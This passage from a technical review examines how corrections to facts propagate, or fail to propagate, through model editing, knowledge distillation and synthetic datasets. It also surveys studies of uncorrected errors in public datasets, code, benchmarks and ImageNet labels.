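A developer with many fine-tuned models could calculate B′ − B once and add it to each of them. None of the studies above tests this for an edited fact. *One for All* (2025) comes closest, but it leaves the large models' weights unchanged. Its method, OnceEdit, trains a small model on the new facts and combines its predictions with those of a large model. The small model also estimates whether each question concerns an edited fact, and its predictions count more if so.

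When one small model trained on 1,000 facts from zsRE was combined with each large model, the combined systems gave the new answer 99% of the time for Llama 2, 95% for Mistral and 84% for GPT-J. These scores come from the easier kind of test that Yang and colleagues criticised. On CounterFact, the systems preserved only 53% to 62% of the other facts tested. The large models don't need to share a base to use OnceEdit, but, as with SERAC, their weights remain stale.

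The remaining option is to edit each fine-tuned model separately, after its last round of training. No later fine-tuning can then erase the edit, but the edit may damage skills that the model learned after pretraining. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that edited models lost ability in mathematics and programming while their recall of encyclopedic facts remained intact. The paper traces this loss to the sample of text from which methods such as ROME calculate C, the table that protects other facts. Ordinary text does not represent what a model does after instruction training. *Moir* instead has the model write the sample itself, starting each passage from a random token. The company could do this with its own legal assistant, without the developer's training data.

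## Experiments on distilled students and synthetic datasets

A student has its own weights, so correcting its teacher does not change it. If the company in Lille edits its fine-tuned model so that it outputs "two years", hauliers who use the small model trained on the old answers still get "one year". The company cannot add the teacher's weight changes directly to the smaller student, because the two models' weights do not match. It has to continue distilling the student from the corrected teacher or train a new student. PURGE limits how much of a student needs retraining, but only if the developer adopted it before the first training run.

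What the student learns depends on which model generates the training text and what the student is trained to match. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher generates answers and the student trains on the text. In logit-based distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities at each position. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this gives the student guidance after its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's answers.

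### Forward and reverse KL divergence

To match two sets of probabilities, a program needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. Let T(a) be the teacher's probability for answer a and S(a) the student's. Then

forward KL = Σ T(a) ln(T(a)/S(a)),

reverse KL = Σ S(a) ln(S(a)/T(a)).

Both are zero when the models agree exactly. Forward KL weights each answer by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL by the student's.

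Suppose the corrected teacher gives "two years" a probability of 90% and "one year" 10%, while the old student gives them 0.1% and 99.9%. Forward KL is then

0.9 ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.999) ≈ 5.89,

and reverse KL is

0.001 ln(0.001/0.9) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.1) ≈ 2.29.

Both values are large, but they lead to very different training steps. Let q be the teacher's probability for "two years" and p the student's, and let training adjust the student's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A small step raises the log-odds in proportion to

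q − p with forward KL, and

p(1 − p) [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] with reverse KL.

The push toward the corrected answer is about 100 times as strong with forward KL (0.899) as with reverse KL (0.0091). The difference comes from the factor p, which shrinks the reverse-KL step when the student rarely gives the right answer.

Many programs estimate reverse KL only from the tokens that the student writes. This student writes "two years" once in 1,000 answers, and those rare answers provide about three quarters of the expected update toward "two years". A batch of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The rest of the update comes from lowering the probability of "one year", which helps less when there are more than two possible answers. As Song and Zheng explain, lowering one token's score raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. If the student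 gave "five years" 9.9% and "two years" 0.1%, the score for "five years" would rise 99 times as much as the score for "two years".

### Whether new facts reach the student

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested this with facts that a model could only memorize. They made 25 lookup tables that each assigned a random digit to every pair of digits. The students learned 20 of the tables. One kind of teacher also learned the other five, and another learned to combine the known tables in branching calculations. After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, four student models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights solved an average of 79.10% of calculations with new structures, but correctly answered only 13.12% of questions about the five new tables.

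Tang and Yang then changed the direction of the divergence and the source of the text. The table shows accuracy on the new tables.

| Who wrote the training text | Divergence | Qwen3 (4 billion weights) | Gemma 2 (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse KL | 10.95% | 32.95% |
| Student | Forward KL | 54.10% | 94.10% |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 54.05% | 93.00% |

Switching to forward KL made a large difference, while the source of the text had almost no effect. The scoring may exaggerate the failure of reverse KL, though, because each question requires four lookups and an answer counts only if all four digits are right. If mistakes on the four digits were independent, a score of 10.95% would mean that Qwen3 got about 58% of individual digits right. In one published example, the student answered 0135 instead of 8135.

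The students also had no earlier answers for the new tables, so the experiment covers adding facts, not correcting them. Tang and Yang explain that reverse KL hardly penalizes a student for missing a fact it has not learned. That explanation does not quite fit a correction. In the example above, the penalty is large (2.29) because the student assigns high probability to an answer that the teacher rates as unlikely. But the penalty falls very slowly as the probability of the right answer starts to rise.

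A test with real facts used 809 questions about matters that became public in 2026. The teacher answered 84.55% correctly. The student scored 11.25% before distillation with reverse KL and 9.64% afterward, even though the same questions were its training prompts. The main results for these questions do not include forward KL, so they do not show whether it would have worked.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to teach a model facts about natural disasters in 2025. The teacher was the same model with extra information in its prompt. Their theory uses reverse KL, but they found that forward KL worked best in practice, so their result conflicts with the title of Tang and Yang's later paper much less than it seems to.

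The source of the text still affects how much training a student needs. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used forward KL on articles about recent disasters. The student needed about a fifth as many tokens to reach 78% accuracy with text written by the teacher as with its own text, but its own text led to higher final accuracy. Student text is inefficient because the student soon drifts into general statements, and the teacher then has little to correct. The same could happen with the haulier's question. Once the student has written "at least one", even a teacher with the corrected directive in its prompt will probably continue with "year".

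Their method lets the student write until the two models' predictions differ by more than a set amount, then has the teacher write the next token. The method matched on-policy accuracy on the disaster articles with 38% fewer tokens. For Article 9(b), the predictions would probably differ most just before "one", so the teacher would write "two" and the student would learn the rest of the answer from there.

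### Whether teacher errors reach the student

A corrected teacher may still make other mistakes, and editing may have added some. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how such mistakes pass to students. They trained teachers to write lists of eight items but to stop after the seventh about 20% of the time. Before distillation, the students made this error in at most one of 808 samples. After 42 steps of on-policy distillation, their error rate had risen by 13 to 23 percentage points in four model families with forward KL, but by less than 0.05 points with reverse KL.

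Most of the errors were in formatting, such as a missing item or a repeated identifier. One, a wrong number in a database query, was closer to a factual error. Forward KL raised the rate of this error from zero to about 13%, while reverse KL left it at zero.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues scaled up the reverse-KL gradient to the size of the forward-KL gradient, but only at the point where the list could end early. The error then passed to the student in every run on both pairs of models. This supports the explanation in the two-answer example, although the formula did not predict how fast the errors spread.

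Reverse KL delays an error but does not prevent it. When training continued for 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs ended up making the error as often as the teacher. Qwen3 students that already made the error in at least 0.11% of samples picked it up quickly, reaching at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps.

Such errors are easy to miss in testing. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, Qwen3 students wrote almost perfect lists, but they made the teacher's error in about a fifth of randomly sampled answers. A company that checks its student with one answer per question could therefore miss a stale answer that hauliers will sometimes receive.

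### Comparing errors and corrections

Neither formula accounts for whether an answer is true, so at the same probabilities a wrong answer gets the same update as a right one. Reverse KL also favors the student's existing answer. This delays a correct student from learning a teacher's new error, but it also delays the correction of an old error after the teacher has been fixed, which is the company's problem.

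Li and colleagues tested only errors and left open whether rare good behaviour is delayed too. Tang and Yang's results suggest that it is, at least for new facts, but the two experiments used different tasks and training settings. If corrections behave like the errors in *ErrOPD*, a short round of ordinary training on the corrected sentence could help. The student would then occasionally give the new answer, which reverse KL could strengthen.

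Errors and right answers also spread about equally well when a student trains on written answers. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) trained students with 0.6 billion weights to name a child of a given parent. Between 54% and 92% of the training answers were right, depending on how the teachers chose them. At both ends of this range, the students repeated almost 98% of the chosen answers, including the wrong ones, as measured after a program matched each student's answers to the nearest name on a list.

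The students' accuracy therefore depended mainly on the accuracy of their training data. So if the company removes the old examples, written examples with "two years" should teach a student the correction about as well as the old ones taught it the error.

### When the teacher contradicts the corrected text

A developer can also use a teacher while training a student on real documents. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, studied this in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and instruction training that uses a smaller, selected collection. Their student was a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model that had already processed 4 trillion tokens, and the teacher had 7 billion weights. The table gives average scores after another 60 billion tokens.

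| Training | Factual recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Text and teacher, forward KL | 29.0% | 36.1% |
| Text and teacher, reverse KL | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Switch Distillation | 29.3% | 44.7% |

The loss in factual recall was small and almost disappeared after instruction training. For corrections, the cause of the loss matters more than its size. By the start of mid-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain about, but only 5% of those it was least certain about. Most of the facts the student still had to learn were therefore ones on which the teacher gave weak guidance.

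With forward KL, combining text and teacher amounts to training toward a weighted average of the two. If α is the teacher's weight and the next word in the text is w, the target probability for w is

(1 − α) + α T(w).

Suppose α is 0.5, the corrected directive contains "two", and a stale teacher assigns a probability of 10% to "two" and 80% to "one". The student's target is then 55% for "two" and 40% for "one", whereas training on the text alone would set a target of 100% for "two". He and colleagues measured a similar weakening. For the least certain facts, the push toward the right token fell to about half its usual strength.

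The proposed remedy, Switch Distillation, uses the teacher only for the 20% of tokens about which it is most certain and the text for the rest. This works if the teacher's more certain predictions are also more accurate, as they were on average in the paper's data. But a stale teacher can be very certain of the old value, and Switch Distillation might then follow the teacher on the word that the corrigendum changed. The teacher should therefore be corrected before it helps to train a student on corrected text.

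### Starting with a new student

Unlearning and editing can leave traces of the old information in a model's weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student distilled from an unlearned model inherits these traces. They trained models with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then used unlearning to suppress the Korean. The models quickly relearned it when trained on Korean again. Students that started from random weights and learned to match the unlearned models' outputs took much longer to relearn it. In some tests, they were almost as slow as a model that had never been trained on Korean.

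Another experiment shows that knowledge can remain in a model's weights after it stops appearing in the model's outputs. Lee and colleagues took a model that knew Korean and trained it to match the outputs of one that had never seen Korean. Their outputs became nearly identical, but the model that had known Korean relearned it much faster than the other model learned it. A new student trained to match the same outputs did not have this advantage.

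A new student would thus probably not inherit a trace of "one year" that the corrected teacher never expresses. If the company kept training its old student, some of the old association might remain. Later fine-tuning on an uncorrected trade handbook could then bring back "one year" more easily.

However, the new student learns everything that the teacher's outputs do express. If the edited teacher's outputs give the two-year minimum but still state that hauliers may destroy their 2024 records in March 2026, the student will learn both answers. In the arithmetic experiments, distillation also helped less when the unlearning was poor and the teacher still solved 6.8% of the problems it should have forgotten and only 62% of those it should have kept. The experiments removed whole abilities, such as Korean or multiplication, and removing a single fact may work differently.

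To reduce the computing time, Lee and colleagues mixed random noise into the unlearned model's weights and repaired the damage by distillation. With the most noise, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data and needed 60% to 80% of the computing time. That is still far too much for one retention period. A company that was already going to train a new student would get most of the benefit by correcting the teacher first.

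A teacher's outputs can also carry information that nobody would recognize in them. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and had them write number sequences. A small Qwen3 student trained only on these numbers improved from 26.26% to 29.80% on part of GPQA. Numbers from a teacher without the GPQA training raised the score to 28.28%, a difference of only three questions out of 198. When the teachers wrote ordinary answers on other subjects instead of numbers, the gap was ten questions. This is weak evidence about any single fact, but removing every question about working-time records from a synthetic dataset might not remove all of a stale teacher's influence.

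### A teacher with the correction in its prompt

The company does not need to edit the teacher's weights before using it. It can put the corrected text in the teacher's prompt and train the student to give the same answers without the prompt, a method called context distillation. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, used it to add facts about new subjects such as ChatGPT. For each subject, their program:

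1. had a model write five short continuations of a one-sentence definition;
2. computed the model's next-token probabilities for each continuation with the definition in its prompt;
3. trained the same model to match these probabilities without the definition, using forward KL on the tokens after the subject's name.

They then tested the models on other sentences about the same subjects. The table gives perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the right words a higher probability.

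| Method | GPT-Neo (1.3 billion weights) | Llama 2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Distillation, continuations by the model itself | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-3.5 | 25.3 | 7.8 |
| Definition in the prompt | 21.9 | 7.2 |

Distillation with continuations from GPT-3.5 achieved about 60% of the improvement that came from putting the definition in the prompt. It could also update the model on as many as 150 subjects at once. But when the teacher's prompt contained the definition of a different subject, GPT-Neo's perplexity rose to 33.6, worse than with no update, so distillation can also transfer errors from the prompt into the weights.

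The method was less effective at replacing facts the model already knew. On 150 false facts from CounterFact, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 79.3% of direct questions, compared with 100% after editing with ROME. The method also lowered the model's score on related facts that should have stayed the same, from 53.7% to 22.8%. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that blatantly false statements may cause more damage than true ones, so a real correction might do better.

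*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) removes the need to write continuations. It shows the teacher the first part of a document and trains the student to match the teacher's predictions for the second part. The company could use the corrected directive as the document. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that context distillation requires new data and training for each changed text, which makes frequent corrections expensive.

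### How one wrong seed becomes many examples

Synthetic datasets are often much larger than their sources. Shenfeld and colleagues turned about 200,000 tokens of articles into a set of questions and answers roughly five times as large. In the synthetic-document training described earlier, 40,000 documents came from a single description. If a seed document contains an error, the model that writes the dataset can repeat it in many forms. The table lists some forms that the old text of Article 9(b) could produce.

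| Example in the dataset | Wrong answer | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum period for keeping time sheets | Twelve months | Twenty-four months |
| Whether a haulier that keeps its records for 18 months meets the minimum | Yes, with six months to spare | No, it is six months short |
| Whether a haulier may destroy its 2024 records in March 2026 | Yes | No |
| A multiple-choice question with one year as option B and two years as option C | B | C |

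None of the four wrong answers contains "one year", so a search of the answers for that phrase would miss them all. The phrase appears only in the multiple-choice question, and it would still be there after the correction.

Such rewording appears to be common. In the continuations that Padmanabhan and colleagues generated, only 35% to 56% of the tokens also occurred in the definition. Mansurov and colleagues note a similar problem with removing test questions from training data, where string matching misses paraphrases. Searching by embedding similarity would find more paraphrases, but it would also return correct examples about other retention periods, which someone would have to separate out.

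Searching a dataset's text cannot find an error that is only in the teacher's probabilities, which some datasets store with the text. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave the teacher the right definition of a subject but trained the student on continuations about other subjects. The student still learned part of the definition from this text, which did not contain it. Its perplexity on sentences about the defined subject fell from 31.0 to 28.9, and to 26.7 when the researchers added the subject's name to the start of each continuation.

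As with unlearning, correcting only the examples that a search finds may not be enough. Suppose 24 examples ask for the minimum in different words, and the company changes the answer to "two years" in six of them. A student that treats the questions as equivalent minimizes its training loss by giving "two years" a probability of only 25%.

### Regenerating examples from a corrected seed

Regeneration replaces all the examples that came from a seed, so nobody has to recognize the error in each one. To do it, the company has to:

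1. correct the seed and any other seed with the same error;
2. use lineage to find every example that came from those seeds, and delete it with its stored probabilities;
3. have a model write new examples from the corrected seeds;
4. check the new answers;
5. train the student again.

An example can have several seeds, such as the directive and the trade handbook, and correcting one may leave the model with contradictory texts. If the company lost the links between seeds and examples, it might have to regenerate the whole dataset.

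The third step can bring the error back if the writing model is stale. The corrected chunk in the prompt should help, but the experiments with cached text showed that a model may still answer from old information, especially when a question requires a further step. The writing model can also add new errors. Padmanabhan and colleagues inspected continuations and found that smaller models invented much more than GPT-3.5 did.

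Seo and Lim's experiment shows how much the fourth step can matter. Language models can often produce a fact in only one direction. They may correctly name Susana Dosamantes as the mother of the singer Paulina Rubio but fail to name Rubio as a child of Dosamantes. Seo and Lim therefore took a list of possible children for each parent and, for each child, had the teachers score how well the parent's name completed a phrase such as "Paulina Rubio's parent is". With this method, 90.7% of the resulting training answers were correct, compared with 75.2% when the teachers scored the children's names directly and the program adjusted for common names. Students trained on the more accurate answers scored 78.0%, compared with 63.3% for those trained on the less accurate ones.

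The company could similarly have a model calculate the earliest date a haulier may destroy a set of records, then compare that date with the yes-or-no answer in the dataset. Such checks are limited because Seo and Lim's method can only choose among the names on its list. If a stale model bases every proposed answer on one year, scoring those answers will not produce the right one.

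## Measurements of uncorrected errors in public data and models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted an error or a new fact and then tried to change it. Other studies look for existing errors in public data, including many that a publisher has already corrected. Gracia searched four public training datasets for wrong passages in EU acts, mistakes in internet standards and retracted scientific papers, all of which official notices had corrected or withdrawn.

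### Errors found in four datasets

For EU law, Gracia used corrigenda that change only the French, Italian or English version of an act. A program extracted 5,445 replacements from them, each with the old and new wording. The corrections to internet standards were errata marked as verified by the RFC Editor, which publishes the standards. The retractions came from the Retraction Watch database.

| Dataset | Searched for | Still present |
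|---|---|---|
| EurlexResources (EU law) | 2,082 corrected passages | 1,989 (95.5%) |
| FineWeb-2 (French and Italian web pages) | 1,764 corrected passages | At least 124 (7.0%) |
| Sample of FineWeb (English web pages) | 2,321 errata | At least 60 (2.6%) |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 38,422 retracted papers | About 12,200 (32%) |

The rate for EurlexResources is so high because the dataset contains acts as first published. Gracia found no corrigenda among 337,204 documents in three of its files, so the corrections could hardly have entered the dataset. One of the errors is the one-year minimum in Article 9(b). The search could distinguish the old wording from the new for only 70% of the corrections to acts in the dataset, and for fewer than half of those in English.

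Many corrigenda fix trivial slips. In a random sample of 100 of the remaining errors, 46 were serious, meaning that they changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Excluding scope, the most debatable class, the number falls to 20. For example, the Italian version of the EU's database directive refers to "obtaining, verifying and presenting" data, where the corrected text has "or" instead of "and". Of the 46 serious errors, 21 were in acts still in force.

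Gracia had predicted web copies of the error for at least 20% of corrections, but found them for 11.0% of Italian corrections and 2.4% of French ones. These rates are minimums, because Gracia's AI reader checked at most five pages for each correction. For 91% of the errors found, the copy was outside the EU's own websites.

The errata in the FineWeb sample include one for a standard that gives the number of a network setting as 51 instead of 53. Gracia counted an erratum only if a crawler had saved a page with the error more than a month after someone reported it. The corrected text also appeared on a page saved after the report for only 2 of the 60 errata counted. The count depends heavily on which date is used. When Gracia used the date of each erratum's last update instead of the report date, only 2 of the 60 remained, mostly because a database migration in 2019 had updated many of them.

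peS2o contained many retracted papers, especially in health and biology, where it included 48% of those searched for. In a sample of 145 retracted papers, the dataset contained no mention of the retraction for 79%. If the sample is representative, that would be about 9,700 papers in total. Retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the retracted papers found in peS2o, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. peS2o is part of Dolma, the collection from which the SciUnlearn benchmark took its papers.

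The missing labels are available in OpenAlex, a public index of research, which marked 392 of 397 retracted papers as retracted. Even so, 53% of the 397 were cited by a work published a year or more after the retraction. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 Wikipedia pages.

### Failed checks and a single AI reader

Gracia wrote down the method and predictions for each step in advance and set pass marks for checks on random samples, typically 27 right out of 30. Six of these checks failed:

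- The search of EurlexResources got 24 of 30 right. Gracia lengthened the search rule, and the new rule got 30 of 30 right on a fresh sample. The 95.5% depends on this change.
- An attempt to estimate how often web pages copy the errors failed twice, and Gracia replaced it with a count of confirmed copies.
- The matching of retracted papers by title and year got 25 of 30 right. Gracia kept the rule, checked another 150 matches, found 145 right and reduced the total to match.
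- Two checks on citations of retracted papers failed. Gracia replaced one of these measurements with the OpenAlex count and reports the other only as individual cases.

A single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the reading and classifying. Two Claude sessions agreed on 95.8% of the decisions about which errors were serious, but both could have made the same mistakes. Gracia had planned a review by a lawyer but used ChatGPT and Gemini instead, and both had access to Claude's classifications. A law student checked the published legal examples and six model answers, but no person checked the rest.

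Gracia also has a commercial interest in the subject, as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops knowledge tools for businesses and the measuring tool used in the study. In the study's favour, Gracia published the data, scripts and readings, and reported several results that contradicted the predictions.

### What models answered

Claude also wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and the corrected text. Gracia asked five models these questions without giving them documents or web search. The models have 7 to 235 billion parameters, and none is among the strongest current models.

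Of the 295 answers, 57 gave the erroneous version, 70 gave the corrected one and 168 gave neither. The models gave the erroneous version in 45% of the answers that gave either version, or 19% of all answers. The 45% is uncertain because there were only 59 questions (the 95% interval is 31% to 60%). This share was 53% for corrections of scope and 32% for the others, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. On one question about plastics that touch food, all five models said a test was not mandatory, as in the original text, although the corrected text requires it.

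Gracia asked no questions about provisions that had never been corrected. Models also make mistakes about obscure provisions whose published text had no error, so without this comparison nobody can tell how many of the 57 wrong answers were related to a missing correction.

### The labelling test

Gracia then showed the same models each original passage beside its corrected version, in both orders, and asked which one applied.

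| What the model saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages | 53.4% |
| The passages, with the name of the act and the article | 53.4% |
| The same, with each passage's date and "original text" or "corrigendum" | 92.9% |

Without labels, the four larger models chose the second passage 82% to 95% of the time. A model that always chooses the second passage scores exactly 50% in this test, so the 53.4% mostly reflects this position bias. A model might encode some information about the correct version and still score about the same if that information is too weak to overcome the bias.

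With labels, the four larger models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, but the smallest, Mistral 7B, chose it only 65% of the time. The task was easy because the prompt explained that one version came from a corrigendum and the label identified which one. The result is consistent with StaleBench, where showing the year also helped. Neither test shows whether a model would learn the corrected version from labelled training data.

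### Whether the missing corrections caused the wrong answers

Counts like these show that a correction is absent from a dataset, but not that its absence caused a particular answer. The five models may not have trained on these datasets. A model can give the old value because it learned it from another copy or guessed. It can also give the right value without having seen the correction, for example by learning it from another language version of the act.

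Gracia tried to test the link with a model that had trained on MultiLegalPile, the larger legal dataset that includes EurlexResources. This is a masked language model, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. To score a passage x, a program hides each token xᵢ in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens:

score(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | all the other tokens in x).

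If the legal model had learned the errors from training on uncorrected law, it should score the erroneous passage higher more often than its base model does. Gracia predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points. Across 1,602 pairs, the legal model scored the erroneous version higher in 53.0% and the base model in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Gracia divided each score by the number of tokens, the legal model's rate was 4.1 points lower than the base model's.

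This null result does not rule out an effect in other models. The legal model is an older type that does not answer questions, and its training may have been too brief to teach it a single changed word. A direct test would compare B(S) with B(S′), as in the rebuild standard, but no study in this section does so.

### Whether models know which papers were retracted

Retractions allow a more direct test of a model's knowledge, because a program can query a model about whether a named paper has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. All the papers had received a lot of attention online and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the models had a good chance to learn about the retractions.

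GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). All three identified the same 14 papers, while independent guesses at these rates would have agreed on fewer than one. All three missed the same 125. The models therefore contained some information about retractions, but only about a small group of them.

For comparison, Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 papers from eight journals, nearly all of which had not been retracted. When the models were given titles and abstracts, only 28 of almost 49,000 usable answers wrongly identified a paper as retracted. Models therefore rarely label a paper as retracted without some basis. But even when an answer correctly identified a retraction, the reason it included was usually partly or completely wrong. For one valid paper, a model generated an entirely fictitious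 retraction notice with a false journal name and a false charge of plagiarism.

The prompt instructed the models to answer from the title and abstract, which may have lowered their scores. The models often replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction, so they may have searched the abstract for a notice instead of using what they had learned.

The comparison set accidentally included three retracted papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full texts, the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine answers. As in Gracia's labelling test, the models did well when they were shown the label.

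Thelwall also asked the models whether papers in the eight journals contained clear errors. The models flagged most of the papers, and Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of those from each journal. Judgments from models like these therefore cannot substitute for a missing retraction notice. Thelwall tested only models without web search, which assistants can use to look up a paper's status.

### Old versions of code

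Programmers correct software by publishing a new version of a file, and public version histories record most of these changes. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) used such histories to check The Stack v2, a dataset of nearly 583 million file versions that developers use to train models to write code. They report that 17.3% of these versions had a newer one.

A newer version may only add a feature, so the researchers looked for bug fixes by searching the programmers' notes on each change for words such as "fix", "bug" and "error". By this measure, 17.3% of the outdated versions had a newer version that fixed a bug. Outdated versions also happen to make up 17.3% of the dataset, so about 3% of the whole dataset, or roughly 17 million files, has a known fix that the dataset lacks. The keyword search is imprecise, and 3 of the 20 changes that the researchers checked by hand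 were not clearly bug fixes.

The Stack v2 also comes in a smaller version, from which its makers removed near-duplicates and low-quality files.

| | Full dataset | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| File versions | 583 million | 87 million |
| With a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those with a bug fix | 17.3% | 14.4% |

Filtering lowered both rates, but more than a million files with a known fix remained. In the smaller version, 19,944 files had a later change whose note mentioned a publicly catalogued security flaw, and these notes mentioned 6,947 different flaws. Some of the files may never have contained the flaw, because programmers often change other files when they fix a flaw.

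Half the newer versions dated from June 2020 or earlier, and The Stack v2 appeared in 2024, so it could have included many of the fixes. Copying between projects makes fixes harder to include. Of the files that occurred in several projects, 67% had first appeared in a different project from the one the dataset lists as their source. A fix in the original project may never reach the copy, so a dataset builder who checks only the listed source could miss it.

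Jahanshahi and Mockus did not test whether models trained on the old files write more bugs. They consider it likely but note that no direct evidence exists. Gracia's study has the same gap.

### Errors that benchmarks inherit

Researchers often build new benchmarks from old ones. If they copy the answers too, a correction to the old benchmark does not change the new one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found such copied errors by comparing the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. They describe the probability that a model matches a question's official answer as

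P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases, so P goes from c for a very weak model to d for a very strong one.

If the official answer is right, d should be close to 1. If it is wrong, strong models should match it less often than weak ones. For a four-option question with c = 0.25 and d = 0, a model that guesses matches the official answer a quarter of the time, and a very strong model never does. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag the question if d = 0 fits the models' answers better.

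The method flagged 874 questions. GPT-5.4, also one of the 114 models, classified 81% of these as having a wrong official answer or no single right one, compared with 3% of the other questions. The method can also flag a correct answer when strong models choose the same plausible wrong option, so someone still has to check each flagged question.

One of the benchmarks was GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one problem, two neighbours each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The right answer is 240, but GSM8K gives 150. GSM-MC copied this error and made it worse by leaving 240 out of the options. The method flagged only 5 of 1,296 GSM-MC questions, so such errors seem to be rare there. Land and Bikel traced all three of their published examples to GSM8K.

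JudgeBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, and it takes some of its official answers from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. One question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path. Integrating along the path gives 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro's official answer is 198.7, so JudgeBench treats a response with 198.7 as the better one. The method flagged 14 of the 97 questions in this part of JudgeBench.

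### Corrected labels for ImageNet

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has been corrected several times, but most researchers still measure accuracy against the original labels from 2012. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a relabelling of all 50,000 validation images, which found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images deserved more than one label. One photograph wrongly labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, a similar snake from North America.

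Some later test sets reuse ImageNet's photographs and so copy its wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues examined six others that apply ImageNet's categories to newly collected images. They took the images on which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer differed from the label. They did the same for ImageNet with the corrected labels, using only the categories in each test set.

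| Test set | Differs from the test set's labels | Differs from corrected ImageNet labels | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 11.2% | 4.7% | At least 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 14.8% | 2.6% | At least 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.0% | 3.0% | At least 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.4% | 4.7% | At least 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | 9.0% | 5.3% | At least 436 |
| CounterAnimal | 4.8% | 2.0% | At least 293 |

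The first rate is 1.7 to 5.8 times the second. Volkov and colleagues conclude that the test sets inherit and amplify ImageNet's labelling errors. But the comparison cannot show amplification, because the second rate uses the corrected labels and so mostly measures the models' own mistakes, not the 12% of original labels that were wrong.

The estimates of wrong labels also depend on the assumption that the two models make mistakes equally often on both kinds of image. This is doubtful because several of these sets contain images chosen to be difficult, such as drawings or photographs that earlier models got wrong. The estimate is most convincing for ImageNet-V2, whose makers closely followed ImageNet's original method of collecting images.

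Copying the corrected ImageNet labels would not fix these sets, because their images are different. The sets share ImageNet's categories, some of which overlap or have misleading names. Someone would have to revise the categories and then check each set's images against them.

### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Dataset makers sometimes withdraw an entire dataset, usually for ethical or legal reasons rather than factual errors. The effect on derived artifacts resembles that of a retraction, because nobody supplies a replacement.

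The best-known study of such withdrawals, by Peng and colleagues (2021), followed three image datasets: DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. The makers of Tiny Images withdrew it after an audit, described in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), found offensive labels. According to the summary in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), all three remained widely available through file-sharing sites and in derived datasets, and researchers used them hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawals. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) had already reported that people were still downloading MS-Celeb-1M from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers.

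Direct use may have declined since then. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023) found four GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, while Peng and colleagues had found 21. However, GitHub's own search returned none, so Chen and colleagues relied on Google and may have missed some.

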